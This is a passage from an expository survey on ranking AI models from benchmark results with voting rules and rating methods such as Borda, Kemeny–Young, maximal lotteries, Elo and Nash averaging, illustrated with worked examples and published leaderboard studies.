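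More recent work finds that rankings are steadier when the type of test stays the same. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, re-scored language models on five benchmarks using only questions on which no family of models did unexpectedly well or badly, while keeping the original balance of topics and difficulty. The new rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.900 to 0.948 with the old ones, although nearly tied models could change places. They advise against relying on a lead of less than one point without evidence that it survives such a change.

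These results are compatible with the large shifts in *The Benchmark Lottery*, which came from changing the tasks. Middle-ranked entrants may be the most likely to change places. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the models whose places varied most across benchmarks and scoring methods were middle-ranked ones adapted for finance or medicine. One of them ranged over nine places.

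The choice of tests can also unintentionally favour one kind of entrant. Dehghani and colleagues note that seven of the eight tasks they count in GLUE involve the relationship between two or more pieces of text, which suits some neural network designs better than others. In VTAB, a collection of image-recognition tests, two tasks use the same pictures, so those pictures count twice.

### Setting the weights openly

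One response is to state how much each vote counts. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* shows how this could work for someone who wants a cautious language model. Starting from the HELM analysis with eight votes, it counted toxicity five times and bias and fairness three times each, which gave those three metrics 11 of the 16 votes. No model now beat all the others, and seven of the nine voting rules put YaLM, a model from the Russian company Yandex, first. The paper argues that this is better than picking the best model on toxicity alone, because the other metrics still have some influence.

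Balduzzi and colleagues want a method whose result doesn't change when someone adds a copy of a task. That would stop a developer from winning by adding more versions of a favourable test. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that such a method gives the evaluator no way to make one task count more than another.

Both concerns are reasonable, and a tester can address both by removing duplicates before setting weights. Partial overlap is harder to handle. No two of the 54 Atari games in the paper produced the same ranking of the eight agents, so a search for identical rankings would not have found any redundant games, even though some may have tested much the same skills.

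Weights can also be learned from data. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) weights each question so that the resulting ranking matches an outside one, such as one based on human judgements. Weights learned from small and medium-sized models also worked for much larger ones. With this method, researchers choose whose judgements to match instead of choosing how much each test counts.

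Explicit weights show how the winner on the ten tests above depends on which kind of test counts more. The model wins if text has more than half the total weight, and the game agent wins if games do. Equal weight for the two kinds produces a three-way tie, which may be the most reasonable result for someone with no particular use in mind.

### Choosing a representative subset

Running every test can be expensive, so publishers often release a smaller "lite" version. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways the smaller set could represent the full one.

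The first, positional representation, keeps a share of each entrant's good results in the subset. The tester picks a group size g. For every r and ℓ, an entrant that finishes in the top r places on at least ℓ × g of the original tests must finish in the top r on at least ℓ tests in the subset. With 100 tests and a group size of 10, for example, an entrant that comes first on 23 tests must come first on at least two in the subset. For the ten text and game tests with a group size of 2, the subset would need at least three text tests and two games.

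The second definition, positional proportionality, also prevents an entrant from looking better than it should. The share of tests on which an entrant finishes in the top r must be within ε of its share in the full set. If an entrant comes first on 20 of 100 tests and ε is 0.04, it must come first on between 16% and 24% of the subset. Average Borda scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, also change by at most ε. Two entrants whose scores on the full set are more than 2ε apart will therefore keep their order in the subset.

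Procaccia and colleagues prove that a subset of log(2m)/ε² tests is always enough for m entrants, but this can be more tests than are available. For 120 models and an ε of 0.1, it is about 550 tests, and their case study of BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks, had only 141. A computer search found subsets that were smaller than the existing 24-test BIG-bench Lite and matched the full collection more closely.

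Lanctot and colleagues extended the idea to choosing tasks one at a time during an evaluation. In their experiments, choosing tasks by proportional representation reduced errors in the overall ranking faster when rankings differed greatly between tasks.

A representative subset keeps any bias in the original mix of tests. For example, a representative five-test subset of the six text tests and four games would still rank the language model first. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave users to make sure that the full set covers what matters. They also recommend reselecting the subset from time to time, because one that is representative for today's models may not be for later ones.

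### Representing minorities at the top

Another response is to accept that voters disagree and try to rank near the top, for each large group, something that group favors. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) applies this to Arena, a site where the voters are people rather than benchmarks. They compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one.

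Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry, the rating method that Arena uses, puts a, b and c at the top, the three models the minority likes least. Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a population in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c, but every head-to-head result is the same as before. Bradley–Terry cannot distinguish the two populations, because it uses only head-to-head results.

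Local stability requires that, for each model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k models in the top k. In the example, the top three violate this requirement because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f fixes the violation.

In simulations based on Arena data, with users grouped by the type of question they asked, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the requirement for the top four and top five when users within each group largely agreed. Two new ranking methods met it for the top k models at every k. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. When a single group of k models is chosen, the guarantee still allows roughly 16/k of users to support an excluded model. For a top ten, that is more than 100% of users, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

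Moondra and colleagues found disagreements of this kind in about 89,000 votes from Arena. Grok-4 ranked among the top five of 52 models overall but last when only votes in Afro-Asiatic languages were counted. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since some groups had as few as 50 votes. They also selected six models to suit as many voters as possible, and these covered twice as many votes as the overall top six.

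The same requirement could apply to benchmarks, with each test treated as a voter, but it would have little effect with few competitors. In the example with six text tests and four games, the top two are the model and the human. The game agent beats both on 40% of the tests, which is below the limit of one half, so the requirement allows a top two that excludes the agent. It would have more effect on a long list of specialised models, because a top ten could not leave out a model that beat all ten on more than a tenth of the tests.

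## Voting rules that combine the rankings

Once a tester has chosen the votes, a voting rule combines them into one overall order. Reasonable rules can produce different orders from the same votes. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* illustrates this with a small example in which entrants A, B and C compete in five sports. The ranking is A > B > C in one sport, A > C > B in another, C > A > B in two, and B > C > A in the last.

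Many rules need only the number of votes that place each entrant above every other entrant. The table gives these counts, with the margins in parentheses.

| | above A | above B | above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 (+3) | 2 (−1) |
| B | 1 (−3) | – | 2 (−1) |
| C | 3 (+1) | 3 (+1) | – |

C beats A and B by three votes to two each, making it the Condorcet winner, the entrant that beats every other by a majority of votes. A has the largest win, four to one over B.

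### Rules that award points for places

A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place and adds them up over the votes. Plurality gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest, so A and C tie with 2 points and B has 1. Approval voting gives one point to each of the top k entrants. With k = 2, A and C tie with 4 points and B has 2. The Borda count gives 2, 1 and 0 points for three entrants, so A and C tie with 6 and B has 3. The Dowdall rule, one of the eight that Rofin and colleagues applied to language benchmarks, gives 1, 1/2 and 1/3 points, and A and C tie again.

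No other scale of points would separate A and C, because each finishes first twice, second twice and last once. A scoring rule uses only how often an entrant takes each place, so it misses the fact that C finished above A in three of the five sports. (Elo also gives A and C equal ratings on these votes.)

Voting rules differ in how many points they give for each place. Under Borda, moving from second place to first adds as many points as moving from tenth to ninth. Under plurality, which counts only first places, an entrant that comes second on every test scores nothing. Plurality also leaves many ties, because most entrants on a long leaderboard never come first. Rofin and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 systems on GLUE were tied under plurality, and none were tied under Borda or Dowdall.

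The single transferable vote (STV) starts with first places and then uses lower ones. To be the only winner, an entrant needs three of the five votes. A and C have two first places each and B has one, so B drops out. B's vote transfers to C, the next entrant in that ranking, and C wins with three. When STV elects several winners, it also transfers any votes a winner has beyond the number required.

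If each vote comes from one attempt at a right-or-wrong question, Borda ranks entrants in order of accuracy, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* notes. With L entrants, and tied entrants sharing the points for their places equally, a right answer earns exactly L/2 more points than a wrong one, however many others were right. Head-to-head results follow accuracy too, since the margin between two entrants is the difference in their numbers of correct answers. With several attempts per question, a question can rank entrants by how often they solved it, and the rules can then produce different rankings.

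### Rules that compare entrants head to head

A rule is Condorcet consistent if it puts the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. Copeland's method does this by giving an entrant one point for each rival it beats in a majority of votes and half a point for each tie. C scores 2, A scores 1 and B scores 0. The minimax rule orders entrants by the size of their worst defeat, smallest first. C is undefeated, A loses to C by three votes to two, and B loses to A by four to one, so the order is again C, A, B.

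Kemeny–Young scores every possible order of the entrants. For each pair in an order, it counts the votes that rank the pair the same way, then adds up these counts. The order C > A > B gets 3 for C above A, 3 for C above B and 4 for A above B, a total of 10.

| Order | Kemeny value |
|---|---|
| C > A > B | 10 |
| A > C > B | 9 |
| A > B > C | 8 |
| C > B > A | 7 |
| B > C > A | 6 |
| B > A > C | 5 |

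Five votes on three pairs make 15 comparisons, and the winning order disagrees with five of them. No other order disagrees with fewer. The number of disagreements is an order's total Kendall tau distance from the votes, and Kemeny–Young finds the order that minimizes it.

If each vote is a noisy copy of a true order, then under some models of the noise, the Kemeny–Young order is the one most likely to be true. This is one justification for the rule, and it is more convincing for repeated measurements of a single ability than for a set of exams and video games, which may disagree because they test different things.

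*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) had language models evaluate one another's answers to each question. The combined rankings matched human rankings better than the individual models' judgements did. Kemeny–Young gave the closest and most stable match among the rules tested, which included Borda and Copeland.

Ranked pairs sorts the head-to-head wins by margin, largest first. It accepts each win in turn unless that would contradict the wins already accepted. Here it accepts A over B, then C over A and C over B.

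The Schulze method compares chains of wins. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, there is a chain from X to Z, and the chain is as strong as its weakest win, measured in votes. X ranks above Z if the strongest chain from X to Z is stronger than the strongest chain back. In the example, chains of strength 3 lead from C to A and to B. No chain leads back, since nobody beats C. A ranks above B for a similar reason, so Schulze gives C > A > B, the same ranking as ranked pairs.

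These rules agree here because the head-to-head results already form an order, but sometimes such results form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from Stanford's HELM results for Formal Logic, one of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam. They treat accuracy, running time and output length as three votes. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

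Cycles of this kind appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. The search covered 23 models and many sets of three metrics, so most sets of three models may still have a clear order.

Adding six votes to the five-vote example creates a cycle. Two of the new votes are A > B > C, two are B > C > A and two are C > A > B. These six votes favour no entrant, since each comes first, second and third twice. With all 11 votes, A beats B by 8 to 3, B beats C by 6 to 5, and C beats A by 7 to 4.

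There is now no Condorcet winner, and Copeland's method ties all three entrants. Ranked pairs keeps the two larger wins and drops B's narrow win over C, which gives C > A > B. Kemeny–Young, Schulze and minimax give the same order.

### Maximal lotteries

Another way to resolve a cycle is to choose the winner at random, with probabilities derived from a game. Two players each name an entrant without knowing the other's choice. The first player scores the margin of their entrant over the second player's, which can be negative. The second player scores the same amount with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum.

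With the original five votes, a player should always name C, who never loses. In the 11-vote cycle, any fixed choice loses to one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a player should mix them. A maximal lottery is a mixture that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent names. For every entrant Y, the probabilities p must satisfy

p(A) × margin(A over Y) + p(B) × margin(B over Y) + p(C) × margin(C over Y) ≥ 0

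For the 11 votes, the solution is to name A with probability 1/9, B with probability 3/9 and C with probability 5/9. If the opponent names A, for example, the player loses 5 when naming B and gains 3 when naming C, which averages to zero with these probabilities. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the probabilities quickly even with many entrants.

A lottery produces one or more possible winners but not a full ranking, so *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* repeats the process. Every entrant with a positive probability goes on the top level. The method then removes these entrants, solves the game for the rest to find the next level, and continues until none are left. An entrant's score is the number of levels below its own plus its probability. In the five-vote example, C scores 3, A scores 2 and B scores 1. In the 11-vote cycle, all three share a level,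 and C scores about 0.56, B about 0.33 and A about 0.11.

The scores for the cycle put B above A, although A beats B by 8 to 3. In a three-way cycle, each entrant's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B's is proportional to 3 (C's margin over A) and A's to 1 (B's margin over C).

The same effect appears in the paper's analysis of 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). GPT4All beat RWKV by two votes, RWKV beat ChatGLM by 20, and ChatGLM beat GPT4All by two, so GPT4All received a probability of 83% and the other two 8% each. Levels can show which entrants the head-to-head results fail to separate, but the probabilities are a poor way to rank entrants within a level.

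### What the rules guarantee and what they cost

The paper compares nine voting rules by which of three guarantees they meet and by how many computing steps they need for m entrants. The step counts in the table below leave out constant factors and the work of counting the votes.

| Rule | Condorcet consistent | Consistent when sets of tasks merge | Resists clones | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | yes | no | m |
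| Approval | no | yes | no | m |
| Borda | no | yes | no | m |
| STV | no | no | yes | m² |
| Copeland | yes | no | no | m² |
| Kemeny–Young | yes | no | no | m! |
| Ranked pairs | yes | no | yes | m³ |
| Schulze | yes | no | yes | m³ |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes | polynomial in m² |

The guarantee about merging, which social choice theorists call population consistency, is that entrants that win on each of two separate sets of tasks should be the winners when a tester combines the sets. For example, a model that wins on both the text tests and the games should win overall.

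Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule can offer both this guarantee and Condorcet consistency. The five-vote example shows why. A Condorcet-consistent rule must choose C from those five votes. In a separate set of six votes, two each of A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C, each entrant has the same record, so a rule that treats entrants and votes equally must declare a three-way tie.

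C is the only entrant that wins on both sets, so C must win when they merge. But over all 11 votes, A beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 6 to 5. Condorcet consistency therefore requires A to win, so no rule can satisfy both requirements. Borda avoids the contradiction because it is not Condorcet consistent. It ties A and C in both the original five votes and the combined 11.

Maximal lotteries avoid it because their merging guarantee applies to whole lotteries rather than to individual winners. The five votes give C a probability of 1, and the other six give each entrant 1/3. Because these lotteries differ, the guarantee doesn't restrict the combined result, and A can win with certainty. If both sets produced the same lottery, it would not lose on average to any entrant in either set. It would therefore not lose when the margins are added, and would remain a solution.

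This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. A tester who saw C win on one set and tie for first on the other would probably still be surprised to see A win overall. Kemeny–Young has a similar guarantee for complete orders. Its values add up across votes, so an order with the highest value on each of two sets also has the highest value on both together.

A voting rule is resistant to clones if adding or removing a near-copy of one entrant doesn't change whether any of the others win. The Borda count is not. If a developer adds a clone of B to the five-vote example, directly below B in every vote, A and C are no longer tied. A wins by 10 points to 9, because A beats B in more votes than C does.

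Plurality has a different weakness, which is that clones can split the vote. If a clone of C took one of C's two first places, A would lead alone. STV repairs the split because when one clone drops out, its votes pass to the other.

Adding a clone can change the result under Copeland's method when there is a cycle. In the first set of 11 votes, where all three entrants tie, a clone ranked directly below B would give A a second win and B a win over its own copy. C would still have one win and would no longer be tied for first.

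Computing time matters mainly for Kemeny–Young, which has to find the best of the m! possible orders of m entrants. Ten entrants have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can check easily, but 25 have about 1.6 × 10²⁵. Some methods are faster than checking every order, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Rofin and colleagues left the rule out for this reason and noted that researchers often approximate it with Borda.

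Even a table of margins can be too large. For the 52,958 Diplomacy players in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, it would have about 2.8 billion cells. The paper compared only plurality, approval, Borda and Copeland with Elo on that data.

### The rules on real results

The paper includes a small experiment in which the choice of rule changed the winner. It compared seven prompts for having a language model summarize descriptions of invented tourist destinations. Each of the five tasks had three descriptions. A prompt gained points for each question that its summaries answered and lost points for their length. Here are the scores of the three prompts that won under at least one rule.

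| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: keep only what is important | 7.10 | 3.76 | 4.20 | 4.61 | 3.29 |
| 3: keep nearly every detail | 6.58 | 5.77 | 3.28 | 5.49 | 4.19 |
| 6: use simple words | 6.79 | 3.98 | 2.24 | 5.52 | 4.22 |

Prompt 2 came first on two tasks, more than any other prompt, so it won under plurality. It also won under STV, which the researchers had set to elect three winners. Prompt 3 won under Borda with 22 points, one more than prompt 6. But prompt 6 beat every other prompt head to head, so it won under all the Condorcet-consistent rules. It also won under approval voting with k = 2.

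Prompt 6 was the Condorcet winner, but its win over prompt 3 depended on very small leads. It scored higher on three tasks, by 0.21, 0.03 and 0.03 points, and lower on the other two, by 1.79 and 1.04. It also finished last of the seven prompts on task 3, which kept it from leading under Borda. Prompt 3 had the highest average score, 5.06 to prompt 6's 4.55, and would be a better choice for someone who wanted one prompt for all five tasks.

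The paper's test on AgentBench used results from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 25 language models on eight tasks, including querying a database, playing a digital card game and shopping online. GPT-4 came first under every rule, but we can learn little about the rules from this because it was the best model on seven of the eight tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best at web shopping, so plurality gave the other 23 models no points and could not rank them against each other.

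The rules differed on fifth place. Borda and approval placed ChatGLM2 fifth, ahead of Claude Instant, although Claude Instant beat every other model outside the top four in head-to-head comparisons. The Condorcet-consistent rules placed Claude Instant fifth and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 sixth. Repeated maximal lotteries put each of the top six models on its own level, in the same order as AgentBench's weighted average.

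This separated text-davinci-002 from Google's text-bison-001, whose overall AgentBench scores were close, at 1.46 and 1.39. The paper took the different levels as a sign that text-davinci-002 was the stronger model. Text-davinci-002 did beat text-bison-001 on a majority of the eight tasks, but the levels don't show how large that majority was. If it was five to three, reversing one result would produce a tie.

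Text-bison-001 shared the next level with ChatGLM2. Exactly two entrants can share a level only if they tie head to head, because if one beat the other, an opponent could always name the stronger one and come out ahead on average. ChatGLM2's higher score (10.56, against 10.43 for text-bison-001) therefore doesn't mean that it beat text-bison-001. Six of the 17 levels contained pairs like this, so many of the lower places in the ranking separated models that had tied.

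### Borda counts in MTEB

Borda is the main ranking method on MTEB, a widely used leaderboard for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare texts by meaning. In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) expanded MTEB to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. They treat each task as a vote and use a version of Borda that counts a tie as half a win. They also publish average scores, so readers can see how the choice of rule affects the ranking.

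On the multilingual benchmark, with 132 tasks and 12 models, the two methods give the same order except for one model.

| Model | Borda points | Borda place | Average score | Place by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 1,375 | 1 | 63.2 | 1 |
| GritLM-7B | 1,258 | 2 | 60.9 | 2 |
| multilingual-mpnet-base | 830 | 6 | 52.0 | 8 |
| multilingual-e5-small | 784 | 7 | 55.5 | 6 |
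| LaBSE | 719 | 8 | 52.1 | 7 |

The exception, multilingual-mpnet-base, was very uneven. It had the best average of all 12 models at classifying pairs of texts, 81.2, but scored only 39.8 at retrieving documents, where multilingual-e5-large scored 54.1. A very low score can greatly reduce a model's average, but under Borda the worst it can do is put the model last on that task. Enevoldsen and colleagues also list multilingual-mpnet-base among the models that did disproportionately well in the languages their training focused on. Someone who needs a model for many languages might therefore prefer multilingual-e5-small despite its lower Borda place.

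Developers of embedding models now report Borda ranks alongside averages. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which introduces a small model from Google, gives the model's Borda rank and its averages over tasks and over types of task. One table in the paper lists only models with fewer than 500 million parameters, but their Borda ranks are calculated against models of every size. The ranks therefore depend partly on how the small models compare with large ones that the table leaves out.

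*MTEB-BR* (2026), a version for Brazilian Portuguese, reverses MTEB's approach by ranking 93 models on their average over 22 tasks and using Borda as a check. Google's gemini-embedding-001 comes first under both rules, and also when the tasks are weighted by how well they separate the models, so readers who only want to know the leader don't need to decide which rule is best.

Under Borda, developers can still raise a model's rank by choosing favourable test conditions. Many embedding models take a short instruction with each task, and MTEB lets developers supply their own. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tried about 40 instructions per task on six models and 11 tasks. When bge-large used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When the other five used their worst instructions, any model could come first, including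 bge-small, which was last by default.

To get the first result, a developer only needs to try several instructions and submit the best. No single developer could arrange the second on the public leaderboard, because each controls only their own model's instructions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend testing each model with several instructions, or at least reporting how much its scores vary.

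## Ratings and game-theoretic methods

Testers can use a rating to rank entrants and predict results they haven't observed yet, and they can update it after each new result. But a rating can misrepresent the results it was fitted to, as happens with Elo, the best-known rating system.

### Elo and the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper, gives each entrant a positive strength s and predicts

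P(X beats Y) = s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y))

An entrant three times as strong as its opponent should win three games out of four. If strength is 10^(rating/400), this relationship gives the Elo formula for the chance of winning.

Elo and Bradley–Terry therefore make the same kind of prediction, but they usually fit the ratings differently. Elo adjusts ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

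The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has a predicted 76% chance of winning. With K at 32, that player gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss.

Bradley–Terry fitting finds the ratings that make all the results, taken together, most probable. The order of the games doesn't affect these ratings, so the method suits entrants that don't change between games. Researchers often call these Elo ratings too. Bradley–Terry ratings are the usual way to rank language models from people's votes between pairs of answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines such rankings for chat, web search, web development and images.

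Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if all pairs have met equally often, the fitted ratings make each entrant's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher-rated entrant always has more predicted wins than a lower-rated one, so it also has more actual wins. Ranking entrants by rating therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

### Turning places into wins

A tester can treat the order of finish on a benchmark as a set of games, even though the entrants don't play each other. The ranking A > B > C becomes three wins: A over B, A over C and B over C. A ranking of m entrants gives m(m − 1)/2 wins, so ranking ten agents on each of 57 Atari games produces 2,565 wins. The rating formula then predicts how likely one entrant is to finish above another on a similar task.

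If every vote ranks every entrant, an entrant's Borda score is its total number of pairwise wins. Elo therefore gives the same order as Borda, but also predicts the result between each pair.

These 2,565 wins come from only 570 scores. One bad score can make an agent lose nine comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry model treats them as nine independent losses. A margin of error calculated on that assumption would probably be too small.

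### Elo's failures with clones and cycles

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. No set of Elo ratings can match all three figures. The first two need gaps of 35 and 14 points, which would put A 49 points above C, but a 90% win rate needs a gap of 382.

The fitted ratings are a compromise. If each pair plays equally often, they predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. Adding copies of B lowers this prediction, even though A, C and the results between them stay the same. With ten copies of B, it falls to about 62%, because most of the games then involve B, which gives them more weight in the fit. As the number of copies grows, the prediction approaches 57%, the figure for a 49-point gap.

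Adding copies of a player can also make Elo predict the wrong winner. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three have the same rating, so Elo predicts even chances in every game. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating to −63 and raises B's to +63, because A usually loses to both copies and B usually beats them. Elo then predicts that B will beat A 67% of the time, although B wins only 10% of their games.

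Two versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen, form a cycle in actual play, with each usually beating one of the others and losing to the other. Elo ratings predicted that the first version of AlphaGo would win 41% of its games against the second and 58% against Zen. It actually won 70% and 40%, so the predicted favourite was wrong both times.

To handle cycles, they gave each entrant two more numbers, u and v. The predicted log-odds of X beating Y become

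r(X) − r(Y) + u(X) × v(Y) − v(X) × u(Y)

where r is the ordinary rating, on a suitable scale. The two predictions improved to 72% and 46%. But a cycle has no correct order, so better predictions don't settle which program to rank first.

### Elo and the Condorcet winner

Elo can also rank another entrant above the Condorcet winner, the entrant that beats every other one head-to-head. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two votes for A > B > C and three for C > A > B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, but Elo ranks A first.

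| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

A has seven of the 15 pairwise wins and C has six, so Elo rates A higher. The fitted gap of about 53 points predicts that A finishes above C 58% of the time, but A does so in only 40% of the votes.

Someone who prefers Borda to Condorcet-consistent rules may accept A in first place, since A also wins under Borda, but the prediction for A against C is still wrong.

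### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues designed a rating method that would put C first. They started from the Kemeny–Young rule, which selects the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance from the votes.

In terms of ratings, this distance is a loss that counts the disagreements between the votes and the order of the ratings. Each vote that places X above Y adds 1 to the loss if Y has the higher rating, and 0 if it doesn't.

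This loss is hard to minimize by making small adjustments. Changing a rating slightly usually has no effect, but when two ratings cross, the loss jumps. Soft Condorcet Optimization therefore replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

S(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

Here d is Y's rating minus X's. S is close to 0 when X is far ahead, exactly 1/2 when they are level, and close to 1 when Y is far ahead. The constant τ determines how gradual the change is. The new loss is

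loss = sum over all X and Y of (votes placing X above Y) × S(rating of Y − rating of X)

A computer can minimize this loss by gradient descent. It starts all the ratings in the middle of an allowed range, such as 0 to 100, and takes a random batch of votes. It calculates which direction to move each rating to reduce the loss on that batch, moves them all a small step, and repeats with a new batch. If a rating leaves the range, the computer resets it to the nearest limit.

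The five votes show why this favours a Condorcet winner. Because S(d) + S(−d) = 1, opposing votes on a pair cancel out except for a constant and the margin. If A, B and C stand for the three ratings, the loss simplifies to

loss = 4 + 5 × S(B − A) + S(A − C) + S(B − C)

Raising C's rating always reduces the last two terms and doesn't affect the others, so the best fit puts C's rating at the top of the range.

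The same argument proves the general theorem. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every rival, so each term of the loss that contains its rating gets smaller as that rating rises, and the other terms don't change. Any ratings that minimize the loss within the allowed range must therefore give the Condorcet winner the maximum rating.

The range must be limited, because otherwise the loss would keep falling as the winner's rating rose and there would be no best fit. The theorem also allows other entrants to share the maximum. For example, with τ at 1 and ratings between 0 and 1, the best fit puts both A and C at 1. Moving A further above B lowers the loss more than closing the gap with C raises it.

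When ratings range from 0 to 100, the best fit gives C 100, A about 51 and B 0. The gaps are almost equal, although C beat A by three votes to two and A beat B by five to zero. Only the order of these ratings is useful. Unlike Elo ratings, they don't predict how often one entrant will beat another.

Elo uses the same S-shaped curve, but its penalty for a wrong prediction keeps growing as the gap between the ratings grows, while the new loss is at most 1 for each disagreement. Once A is rated well above B, raising A further barely reduces the new loss, so A's five wins over B cannot lift it past C.

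### The cost, and a convex alternative

The new loss is not convex, so gradient descent may settle at a low point that isn't the lowest, and the theorem applies only to the lowest. Another method can get within a chosen distance of the lowest point, but it may take exponential time. In the experiments, it often failed numerically with five or more candidates.

Lanctot and colleagues tested gradient descent on 12,680 sets of votes from PrefLib, a public library of elections and other rankings. They grouped the sets by number of candidates. Gradient descent put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of the sets that had one in the groups with up to 500 candidates, but in only 56% of those with more than 500. They also compared its rankings with the exact Kemeny–Young order for sets of up to ten candidates, and on average no more than about 4% of pairs were in the opposite order. Non-convexity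 therefore seems to be a modest problem for leaderboards of ordinary size.

Ratings can also be fitted with a Fenchel–Young loss, which is convex and so has no false low points. This method adds random noise to the ratings, sorts the entrants, and compares their places with those in a vote. It then adjusts each rating in proportion to the difference in places. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent is guaranteed to approach the best fit.

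But the best fit under the convex loss may not put the Condorcet winner first. It makes each entrant's expected place match its average place in the votes, so it gives the Borda order when every vote ranks every entrant. In the five-vote example, A's average place is 1.6 and C's is 1.8, so A comes first, as it does under Elo. Lanctot and colleagues recommend the sigmoid loss for people who care about Condorcet winners, and the convex loss for those who want guaranteed convergence or prefer to weight results by win rate.

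### Nash averaging

Soft Condorcet Optimization still counts every vote equally, so adding copies of a task can change the ranking. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, sets the task weights by solving a game.

Nash averaging uses a two-player game like the one behind maximal lotteries, except that the first player chooses an entrant and the second chooses a task, each with whatever probabilities they like. The first player wins the entrant's score on that task, and the second loses the same amount. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. An entrant's rating is its average score across tasks, weighted by the tasks' equilibrium probabilities. If there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one with the most evenly spread probabilities.

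Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the problem of duplicated tasks with three entrants and three tasks, then add a fourth task that is a minor variant of the third. The scores and Nash averages follow.

| Entrant | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Mean of first three | Mean of all four | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 | 85.00 |
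| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.50 | 85.06 |

The extra task reverses the order of the ordinary means but does not change the Nash averages. With or without it, the equilibrium gives task 1 a weight of about 70% and task 3 about 30%. More weight on task 1 would raise A's average, and more on task 3 would raise C's, so this mix keeps the best entrant's average as low as possible.

An exact copy of a task can't change the ratings, because it gives the task player no new option. If the original task had a weight of 30%, it and the copy can have 15% each, and every entrant's average stays the same. Copying an entrant doesn't change the ratings either. When entrants play each other, both players choose an entrant and the payoffs are log-odds of winning, so the method is close to a maximal lottery. In the earlier cycle with 90% win rates, A, B and C each have a weight of one-third. If a copy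 of C enters, C and its copy get one-sixth each, and all the entrants stay tied.

The drawback of this protection is that some results do not affect the ranking. Task 2 has zero weight, even though it is A's best task and A beats C on it by 19 points. The method itself also produces the tie for first place. At equilibrium, every entrant that the first player might choose must have the same average, because otherwise the player would drop the weaker ones.

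### Nash averaging on Atari

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applied Nash averaging to normalized scores for eight agents on 54 Atari games. Only four games received any weight, and four agents tied for first. Nash averaging treats evaluation as a contest between two players, one choosing among the agents and the other among the Atari games. Unless there are exact ties in the calculations, both players spread their probability over the same number of options, so with eight agents at most eight games can receive weight, no matter how many are included.

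The paper then added a human and a random player, and the weight shifted to different games. This is a serious drawback for anyone comparing two of the original agents, since their ratings may now depend on an almost entirely different set of games.

If the scores stay fixed, an entrant that scores lower than another on every task can't affect the equilibrium, because nobody would choose it. But Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled each game's scores using the lowest and highest among the entrants. With this rescaling, even a random player can change the weights by setting a new minimum.

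In their own Atari analysis of 20 entrants and 54 games, the human tied with the best agents. They suggested that agents had appeared superhuman because the collection had too many games that favored the agents and too few that tested specifically human skills. The suspicion is reasonable, but the tie is weak evidence for it, because an entrant can tie for first place by doing well on a few games that the others find hard, and the method then gives those games most of the weight.

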